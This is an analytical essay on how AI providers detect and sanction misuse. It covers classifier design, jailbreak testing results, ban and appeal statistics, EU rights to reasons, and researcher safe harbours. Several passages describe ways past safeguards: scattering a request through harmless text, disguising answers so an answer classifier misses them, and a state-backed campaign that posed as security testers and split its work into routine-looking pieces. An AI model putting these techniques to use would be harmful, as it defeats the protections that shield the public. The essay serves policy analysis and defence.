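Anthropic's statement that a block does not by itself indicate a violation is consistent with this arithmetic. A provider can justify a block as a precaution even if most blocked requests are harmless, but precaution doesn't justify a finding that the user broke the rules.

The company hasn't always distinguished the two so clearly. In an earlier version of the policy, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, it said that it might block outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy". A user whose output was blocked could reasonably have thought they were being accused of violating the policy.

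Another change goes the other way. The earlier text allowed Anthropic to suspend users if it learned that they had violated the policy, whereas the current one allows this if it suspects that they may have. A flag with a 9% chance of being right is arguably enough for suspicion. Anthropic may well want stronger evidence in practice, but the policy doesn't require it.

Providers can record blocks and breaches separately. They can log a block as an event, with the time and the classifier's score. A breach should require a separate entry in which a reviewer names the rule and the evidence. Otherwise, someone who opens the account later may mistake thirty blocks for thirty breaches.

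### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic researchers described how to build such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The method starts with a "constitution", a written description of what content to forbid and what to allow. A language model uses it to generate many example prompts and answers, and the classifiers learn from these along with a large pool of harmless text. The first system had one classifier for the prompt and another that scored the answer as the chatbot produced it.

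*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

The researchers also found two ways past the old design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, so that the prompt classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the answer classifier didn't have. When the researchers tried two attacks that used such disguises on a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, so a forbidden answer obtained this way may be wrong.

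The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It took about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, so the researchers added a first stage that uses less compute, screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. This stage can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because an alarm only leads to a closer check.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that the system applies to numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing. In an example with Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one alarming word wouldn't set it off. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the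 small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Flags from both are therefore stronger evidence than two flags with the same cause, and the same principle applies when judging an account.

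Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as successful if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Successful attacks | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
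|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The researchers also cite a drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design refused only 0.073% when they rebuilt it for this comparison, so the new architecture explains a small part of that drop. The two-stage version without a probe refused even less.

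The evidence for greater security is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one successful attack, which took 30 hours. If that version were no more secure than the separate classifiers, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding so few. No one found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on most questions in a field) that could answer all eight questions in comparable detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks against the version without a probe, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

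Even a flag from this classifier would be weak evidence against a user. In a trial on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. At that rate, 10 million requests would produce 5,000 flags. If one request in a million were a genuine attempt to get help with such a weapon, only ten of those flags, or 0.2%, would be right, even if the system caught every attempt. Given the stakes, the company can reasonably block all 5,000 requests, but it would be unreasonable to treat everyone who sent them as seeking a weapon.

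### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for biological misuse.

Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Protection was uneven, as jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours and those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak, since capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the longer times to engineering work on the safeguards.

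Hours of expert time may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to break them.

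The result for Fable 5 is compatible with the red-team study in which 2.7% of attempts on that model succeeded, because that study counted single harmful answers, whereas FAR.AI looked for a method that worked reliably. But an attacker doesn't have to use the best-protected model, and most people who want to hurt someone can afford $300. Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, so a company that falls short of it can hardly argue that the missing defences are impractical.

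Tests that reward only refusals are flawed because a chatbot that refused everything would get the top score. The newest independent measure, the Safety Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, also checks whether models answer harmless requests. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index, launched on 1 December, combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which uses common adversarial techniques. A good score should therefore mean that a model can handle the prompts that circulate on forums and still be useful. It is weaker evidence that the model can withstand an expert who spends a week trying to manipulate it.

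### A campaign disguised as security testing

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded a few times. Its operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. They also split the work into pieces that looked routine out of context.

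A genuine penetration tester could truthfully have said much the same. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection in September. Anthropic then investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

The case strongly supports reviewing whole accounts, since the separate requests had passed. It also shows the risk of taking the easy way to fix the tester's false positives, which is to have the software ignore anything that resembles security work, because a provider that did this would have missed the spies too.

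The chats didn't show whether the 30 organisations had agreed to the work, which was the fact that separated these users from honest testers. A reviewer could ask the organisations, or the provider could require proof of permission before allowing such work. Both take time, and an honest tester may not want to name her clients.

### Conversations that the provider can't see

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may have good reasons to choose terms under which the provider stores no conversations. Live classifiers still work on their traffic, but nobody can review the conversations later. The provider might keep a count of blocks if its contract allows, but reviewers couldn't see what was blocked. This can hurt honest customers too, because there is no transcript to clear them.

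Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who reach Claude through cloud platforms and authorised resellers, but it may know much less about them than about its own subscribers. These intermediaries may also add their own filters, which have their own gaps. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter for suspected child sexual abuse material that checks only the images in requests to Claude, not the model's output. When it blocks a request, the platform returns the status code that normally indicates success and gives the reason in the accompanying message. A business that logs only error codes would therefore not notice that one of its users had triggered the filter.

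Unauthorised resellers make manipulation harder to detect. Anthropic forbids services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them. When customers share a subscription this way, dozens of strangers may have one account history. An attacker's requests can get lost among everyone else's, and if the provider notices them and blocks the account, the honest customers lose access too.

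A user who runs an open-weight model on their own machine sends no prompts to the developer, so the developer has no live score, stored conversation or account to review. The user can also remove any filter that came with the download. Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that a developer loses much of its power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the files have spread. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

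The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A closed model's filters may therefore keep a dangerous ability out of reach for only about half a year, after which an attacker can download an open-weight model with a similar ability.

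### Two decisions in late 2026

The Chinese developer Moonshot responded to this problem by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training text and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026, while keeping the model's general programming skills. The company said it did not want its open models to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

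Moonshot's cuts to its new model's hacking skills had a real but limited effect. In the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so users who download the new model still get much more hacking ability than they had before.

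Removing knowledge from a model protects against clever prompts better than training it to refuse, because a prompt can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. But removal also weakens the model for honest users such as penetration testers, and a verification programme can't give them back the missing skills. Someone who downloads the model can also restore some of those skills by training it further, if they have enough computing power and the right data.

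In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. The pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic could wait for its filters to improve because it runs its models on servers it controls.

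This was separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the training delay was mainly to give the company time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

Amodei's quoted explanation contains no error rates, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the classifiers were missing too many attacks or blocking too many honest users. A more capable model makes both problems harder to accept. For example, if a provider blocks a message when at least 2% of the people sending it mean harm, and a new model makes each harmful answer ten times as damaging, the provider should by the same calculation block at about 0.2%. Unless its classifier improved, it would have to refuse many more honest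 users or accept more risk.

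## Choosing a sanction and hearing appeals

A provider choosing a sanction may be wrong about the breach. A mistaken warning does an honest user little harm, but a mistaken ban may take away stored work and a tool they need to earn a living. A provider can therefore justify a warning on evidence much too weak for a ban.

### From a warning to a police report

Anthropic reserves the right to warn users, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. A warning is the mildest of these sanctions. It also improves the evidence, because a user who tries again after a clear warning can hardly claim they didn't know about the restriction.

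Throttling slows an account, which hinders automated search far more than ordinary use. If a prompt works once in a hundred tries, a program that sends it 90 times in a minute has about a 60% chance of success. If the provider allows only ten tries a day, the chance on the first day is just under 10%, and reviewers have more than a week to look at the account before the program reaches 90 attempts.

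A provider can also restrict only one feature. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists such measures as stopping a user from sharing particular content or restricting access to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a special purpose. Suspension stops all use temporarily, while termination stops it permanently.

Whether to tell the authorities is a separate decision, because it depends on the danger to other people. The police may need to visit a user who describes a plan to attack a school, even if that user never tried to get round a safeguard. They have no reason to be involved when someone spends a month making a fictional character swear, though the provider may eventually act. Anthropic has committed to reporting child sexual abuse material and cases in which a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026),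 OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Under this approach, the woman who posed as a nurse to help her father deserves a warning at most. The man who assembled a password stealer from innocent-looking parts and the stranger who lied to learn a poisonous dose should both lose their accounts. If the stranger seems to have a victim in mind, the provider should also call the police.

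### What three providers promise

Anthropic lists sanctions short of a ban, though the list doesn't oblige it to start with the mildest. SpaceXSI's consumer terms offer users much less. The company may suspend or terminate access, cancel a subscription or delete an account "at any time without notice" if it determines, "at our sole discretion", that the user broke the rules or that their use could cause risk or harm. It may do the same to an account inactive for more than 120 days. The user gets no refund unless the law requires one, and can appeal by writing to the support address.

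The words "sole discretion" make such a decision hard to challenge. A user who sues must prove more than a mistake by the company, because the terms depend on what the company determined, not on what the user did. Texas law governs the terms outside Europe, and unlike many US states, Texas doesn't read a general duty of good faith into every contract. A user who wins can usually recover at most $100 or what they paid, whichever is greater. In Europe, SpaceXSI needs a "reasonable and valid basis" to cut off a user, but a change in the company's own financial circumstances may count as one.

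OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the reasons for a warning, and says that continued violations may lead to further restrictions or permanent account closure. For some violations, it first gives the user a chance to correct the problem. On its services for individuals, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans accounts for "egregious behavior" only in very limited circumstances. But it has a zero-tolerance policy for using its tools to assist violence, and may immediately close all of the user's accounts. A user who tries one mild jailbreak will therefore probably get a warning, although OpenAI doesn't guarantee it.

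OpenAI lets users contest warnings, suspensions and closures, usually through a link in the notice. In the UK, it aims to review appeals within 10 business days, though complex cases may take longer. But it says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons, so a user may have to appeal without knowing what they are supposed to have done.

Users banned by Anthropic can log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form and export their data, though the company may restrict the export depending on the violation. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can also request a review. Anthropic warns business customers depending on how much violating conduct it sees across the whole account. A shop could therefore receive a warning because of what a hundred unrelated visitors typed, and it would need to know which conversations caused the warning before it could act on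 them.

A notice can be more informative without helping attackers avoid detection. It can name the rule and give the date of the conversation but leave out the classifier's score and the pattern it detected. An honest user can then explain what they were doing, and an attacker learns little except that the provider noticed.

Users who get no answer to an appeal may be tempted to open another account. Anthropic forbids this, and forbids others to lend an account to someone it has banned. SpaceXSI bars anyone it has previously removed. A person banned by mistake can therefore break the rules by trying to keep using the service, and a fair reviewer would disregard that breach after finding that the original ban was wrong.

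### Eleven million bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that from January to June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting* give figures for earlier periods. The campaign site No AI Lockout repeats the company's appeal figures for late 2025 on its *Public Data* page.

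| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Appeals per ban hardly changed, so a greater readiness to appeal doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic may have introduced a detection method that makes more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, and the totals are compatible with either explanation.

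Anthropic's published ban figures also don't show how many bans were for manipulation. Its help page lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. The total therefore counts someone who signed up from an unsupported country for ordinary use the same as someone who bypassed the biology safeguards. Manipulation could account for one ban in a hundred, which would be 114,000 in the first half of 2026, or one in 10,000, which would be 1,140, and the published figures give no reason to favour either estimate.

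The ban totals count accounts, and one spammer with a script can open thousands. They leave out warnings, throttling and temporary suspensions, which may be the usual response to a first jailbreak. They also don't show how long appeals took or how many of the banned users were paying customers.

Estimates from the appeals of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake vary too widely to be useful. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, the error rate would be about 0.4%. If users who didn't appeal had as good a case as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because people who run accounts by the thousand have little reason to appeal each one, but it is probably above 42,000, since some honest users give up.

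For comparison, Agence Europe reports that online platforms in the EU overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years. Those decisions include removals of single posts, which are very different from account bans. A lower reversal rate at Anthropic could mean that its bans are more accurate or that its reviewers are harder to persuade.

The volume of appeals alone makes careful review difficult. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes to review, the work would require about 74 full-time reviewers. Ten minutes is enough to read a short chat, but not to decide whether a month of programming questions came from an attacker or a security professional.

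OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* gives no totals for bans or appeals, though it does for government data requests and for the company's reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children (126,597 in the first half of 2026). OpenAI also publishes data on its enforcement in the EU, broken down by type of violation and restriction, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company files warnings under "suspension" and may count several actions for one piece of content. Adding up the entries would therefore overstate the number of people who lost access.

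The child-safety totals are also weak evidence about manipulation. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in the same six months, and 84% came from matching uploaded files against known abuse images, which doesn't involve judging the wording of a prompt.

### Mistaken bans

The overturned bans are the best evidence that providers ban innocent people in large numbers. Individual stories are harder to assess because the user usually tells only one side, and the provider, which has the records, seldom replies in public, partly to protect privacy.

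In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a programmer reports that he lost his account over an accusation of child sexual exploitation. He suspects the cause was a bot he had built to moderate a chat group, because its instructions described what it should delete. If he is right, the provider mistook a rule against abuse for an attempt at it. That mistake would be easy to make, since moderation instructions have to mention the content they prohibit. The ban notice also referred to an earlier warning, which he says he never received.

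In *Account Deactivated*, another forum user reports that OpenAI closed an account on 9 July 2026 and rejected the appeal without explanation. The user had built AI agents on the service and shown them to colleagues, some of whom then bought business subscriptions. In October 2026, another chatbot user complained that he had been banned after reverse-engineering his own television, though he is the only source for that explanation. Anthropic's policy explicitly allows security research on systems the user owns, but a conversation about getting past a television's protections looks much the same whether or not the user owns the television.

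Some users who say they were wrongly sanctioned did break the rules and have reason to leave that out. But an innocent user could hardly offer better evidence, because the provider may not have told them which conversation led to the sanction. Giving specific reasons would help outsiders as well as the user, because outsiders could compare the accusation with the user's reply.

### Tumbler Ridge

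A provider can also ban the right person but fail to keep them out. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but it said she evaded the ban with a second account.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software detected the account, and human reviewers then considered a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public. The company then gave that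 account to the police.

O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened the second account. If she opened it after the ban, OpenAI's checks on new accounts failed. If she already had it, the company failed to look for her other accounts when it closed the first. OpenAI's April statement mentions both banning a user's other accounts and detecting attempts to open new ones.

OpenAI also changed its rule on referring cases to the police. Its reviewers can now refer a case even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that the company's software uses to detect possible violence. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

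The company had begun refining those criteria several months before the letter, but O'Leary does not mention that it re-examined the accounts it had banned under the old ones. A provider that lowers its threshold for calling the police has good reason to review its recent bans, because the most worrying users are likely to be among the people it banned.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort" for the families, CP24 (2026) reported. He argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and asked for a national minimum standard. A common standard would stop a company from setting its threshold high to save itself trouble. Any lower threshold would also send the police more reports about people who were writing thrillers or venting anger, and a visit from armed officers can harm them.

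Nobody knows whether a police visit or a more effective ban would have prevented the killings. OpenAI's letter describes no jailbreaking, so the case is poor evidence about how dangerous manipulation is. It does show that closing an account may not stop the person who used it. A ban can even make a dangerous person harder to monitor, because the first provider can't see what they do on another company's chatbot.

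### Whom a ban deters

The expected cost of breaking a rule is the chance of detection multiplied by what the user would lose. If the chance is 30%, the expected cost is $6 for a person who would lose a $20 account and $15,000 for a business that would lose access worth $50,000. Someone using a free account risks only the trouble of opening another.

The threat of a ban therefore works best on those with a product to protect. A business customer facing a $15,000 expected loss has reason to monitor its own users and to ask permission before testing anything. A $6 loss might deter someone mildly curious about what the chatbot will say, but not a fraudster who expects to make $500 from a convincing letter. It also won't deter someone who, like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, doesn't expect to live.

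Keeping banned users out matters more than improving detection. Doubling the chance of detection from 30% to 60% raises the expected cost of losing a $20 account from $6 to only $12. Suppose instead that future access to the chatbot is worth $2,000 to the user, and the provider has a 50% chance of recognising them when they return. A ban then costs them $20 plus half of $2,000, or $1,020, and the expected cost is $306 even at a 30% chance of detection.

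People who plan for a ban are the best at returning after one. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that others had used fraudulent accounts to distill its models, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Anthropic's policy forbids this without its permission. Suppose a $20 account yields 1,000 useful answers before the provider closes it. A million answers would then take 1,000 accounts and cost $20,000, a small expense for a company that wants a competitive model. Bans still raise the price and slow the work, but such a company will treat them as a business expense.

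A provider can make bans even harder to evade by checking identity documents or by closing groups of linked accounts together. Honest users then have to give up some privacy, or risk losing their accounts because of a mistaken link.

Mistaken bans are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. A user's incentive to obey depends on how much breaking the rules raises the chance of a ban. A security firm whose lawful work resembles an attack might have a 30% chance of losing its $50,000 access if it breaks the rules and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Obeying then saves it an expected $10,000, rather than the $15,000 it would save if innocent users were never banned. The firm also faces an expected loss of $5,000 even if it obeys, which may persuade it to move to a competitor. An appeal process that restores access to most innocent customers but few guilty ones increases the difference between the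 two risks, so spending money on appeals strengthens deterrence.

### The right to reasons in the European Union

Some European users have a legal right to the explanation that OpenAI says it "may" give. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend or close an account because of something the user provided. The statement must include the facts relied on, the rule, any use of automated means, and how to challenge the decision. The duty applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, so where it covers SpaceXSI's services, the company can't terminate a European user's account "without notice".

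Article 20 adds a right to complain, but only against online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. Small companies are exempt. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after its decision, and it can't decide them by software alone. Under Article 21, a user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body, whose decision doesn't bind either side.

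Articles 17 and 20 were not written with chatbots in mind. ChatGPT stores what its users type, which is a good reason to treat it as a hosting service under Article 17. Article 20 fits private conversations badly because it is meant for public content, and it fits the public catalogue of custom GPTs and OpenAI's developer forum much better. OpenAI includes all of these in its transparency report under the Act, and states that users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20. That wording doesn't make clear whether users can challenge a ban for a jailbreak in a private chat.

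The EU's most prominent decision about chatbots leaves open whether Articles 17 and 20 apply to them. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The company has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Those duties don't include Articles 17 and 20, which apply to hosting services and platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat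 function separately.

Claude is in a similar position to ChatGPT, but with fewer users. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. Anthropic had well below 45 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2025, so the additional duties for larger services don't apply to it. Articles 17 and 20 don't depend on that threshold, so users of the features within the Act's scope still have those rights.

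Grok's users have different rights depending on where they use it. X is an online platform, so both articles apply if it suspends someone's account over what they typed to Grok there. Agence Europe quotes a Commission source who contrasted ChatGPT with Grok because Grok is part of a social network. Someone who sends the same prompt through SpaceXSI's separate app has a weaker claim, for the same reasons as a user of ChatGPT's private chats.

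ChatGPT's designation may at least improve the published figures. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation lets approved researchers request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. If regulators accept that mistaken bans are a risk to fundamental rights, researchers could ask how many accounts OpenAI closed for circumvention and how many of those decisions it reversed.

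## Letting researchers test the safeguards

Someone has to attack a provider's safeguards to find out whether they work, because figures on bans can't show this. A realistic test uses the prompts an attacker would use. To find out whether a chatbot would help a poisoner, a researcher has to ask as a poisoner would, giving the same false job title and rewording the request in the same way after a refusal. She therefore breaches any rule based on a user's immediate aim.

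OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and a researcher can break this rule even if the test doesn't get past any safeguards. The ban was already in the October 2025 usage policies. The current version also allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", within limits meant to stop users from training rival models. Someone who measures how often ChatGPT refuses requests for malware is both benchmarking the model and testing its safety. OpenAI could remove the conflict by explaining what counts as an invitation to test.

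### Evidence that the terms deter research

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and described their own and their colleagues' experiences. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but described one case in which Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that it plagiarised existing pictures. The artist, Reid Southen, is one of the paper's authors.

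Suspensions can also affect people who keep their accounts. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait for someone else to go first, and some share their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also have an incentive to study milder attacks than the ones that worry them most. Much of the work used Llama 2, which researchers could download and attack without risking an account, but it lacks a commercial chatbot's classifiers. A talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that researchers may fear that testing a company's models will hurt their chances of getting a job there.

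This is good evidence that suspensions happened, but it doesn't show how often. It comes from informal discussions among people who wanted the rules changed, and the paper doesn't count abandoned projects. Longpre and colleagues also write that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and plenty of researchers published jailbreaks anyway. But the discussions left out people who had decided against such research, whom the terms would have deterred most.

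More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) summarised the review's finding that none of the seven developers protected outside testers comprehensively.

### Invitations, bounties and verification

The oldest form of permission is an invitation to a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's consent. Anthropic has invited government testers from the US and the UK. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how these testers built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic then used to improve its defences. Invited testers don't risk their accounts, but the provider chooses them. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among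 researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes.

Bug bounties reach more people, but they may exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that does so, though the company periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. The public programme accepts third-party prompt injections that can hijack a victim's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold saves staff from investigating attacks that worked only by chance, but it also excludes serious flaws. A malicious web page that hijacks only 1% of visiting agents would still hijack 100 out of 10,000.

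Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its general bounty (May 2026 version) and asks people to report them by email, but it has a separate programme for them. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. They get free access to a version of the model with the current classifiers switched on and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026 Anthropic announced another programme, for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from Fable 5.

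People outside these programmes can report universal biology jailbreaks through a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. A user who finds a jailbreak by accident can safely assume that Anthropic wants to hear about it. But the usage policy still requires "prior authorization" to search for one deliberately, and neither an email address nor a form clearly provides it.

Bounties also pay for results, and most testers find nothing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot, and that four teams shared $55,000. That is about $160 per participant. A bounty is therefore a poor way to fund a study that might find the safeguards sound, although that finding would also benefit the public.

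Verification programmes let approved users do security work with a model, but they don't give permission to test the model itself. An individual such as a bug hunter can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with a government photo ID, and the company aims to decide within two days. Approval loosens the cyber safeguards, but the usage policy still applies, including its ban on jailbreaking, so a verified tester can use Claude to look for vulnerabilities in her employer's server but can't attack Claude itself. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations.

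Biologists have less choice. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as an invitation-only trial with reduced biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. These programmes still help with enforcement, because a toxicologist with suitable access doesn't need to disguise an honest question, so reviewers have fewer harmless jailbreaks to deal with.

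| Route | Who can take part | Does it allow attempts to jailbreak the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Invited red team | People the provider selects | Yes, within the agreed work |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | No, except in separate private campaigns |
| Anthropic's general bounty | Researchers who follow its rules | No, but Anthropic accepts reports by email |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes, for universal biology jailbreaks |
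| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Security researchers | Anthropic asks for cyber jailbreaks |
| Cyber Verification Program | Verified individuals and organisations | No, it loosens cyber safeguards for other security work |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Invited researchers | Its purpose is research with looser biology safeguards |

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a published promise not to punish people who follow stated rules, whether or not the provider has selected or paid them. Longpre and colleagues ask for two such promises, one legal and one technical. Under the legal promise, the provider would agree not to sue over good-faith research, waive the terms that forbid it, and treat it as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute against unauthorised access to computers. Under the technical promise, the provider would make reasonable efforts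 not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any that it suspended by mistake.

The second promise matters at least as much as the first, because a provider can stop most research on its chatbot by closing researchers' accounts, without taking legal action. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

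No company can promise immunity from criminal law. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced four years ago that it would stop seeking CFAA charges over good-faith security research. That policy may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racist jokes or bad medical advice, since neither is a security flaw in the usual sense. Some tests are illegal no matter who consents to them, such as trying to make an image generator produce sexual images of children.

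Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and some academic safety research. Klyman and colleagues add that Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its service if researchers disclosed what they found, and that Anthropic created its jailbreak bounty after the paper appeared. But OpenAI later banned unsolicited testing, and a researcher who relied on its safe harbour would now have to explain why the ban didn't apply to her.

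Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. Anthropic's general bounty programme still limits its promise not to sue to people who "in our sole determination" made a good-faith effort. It generally presumes good faith in people who follow its guidelines, but that offers little reassurance to jailbreakers, since jailbreaks are outside the programme.

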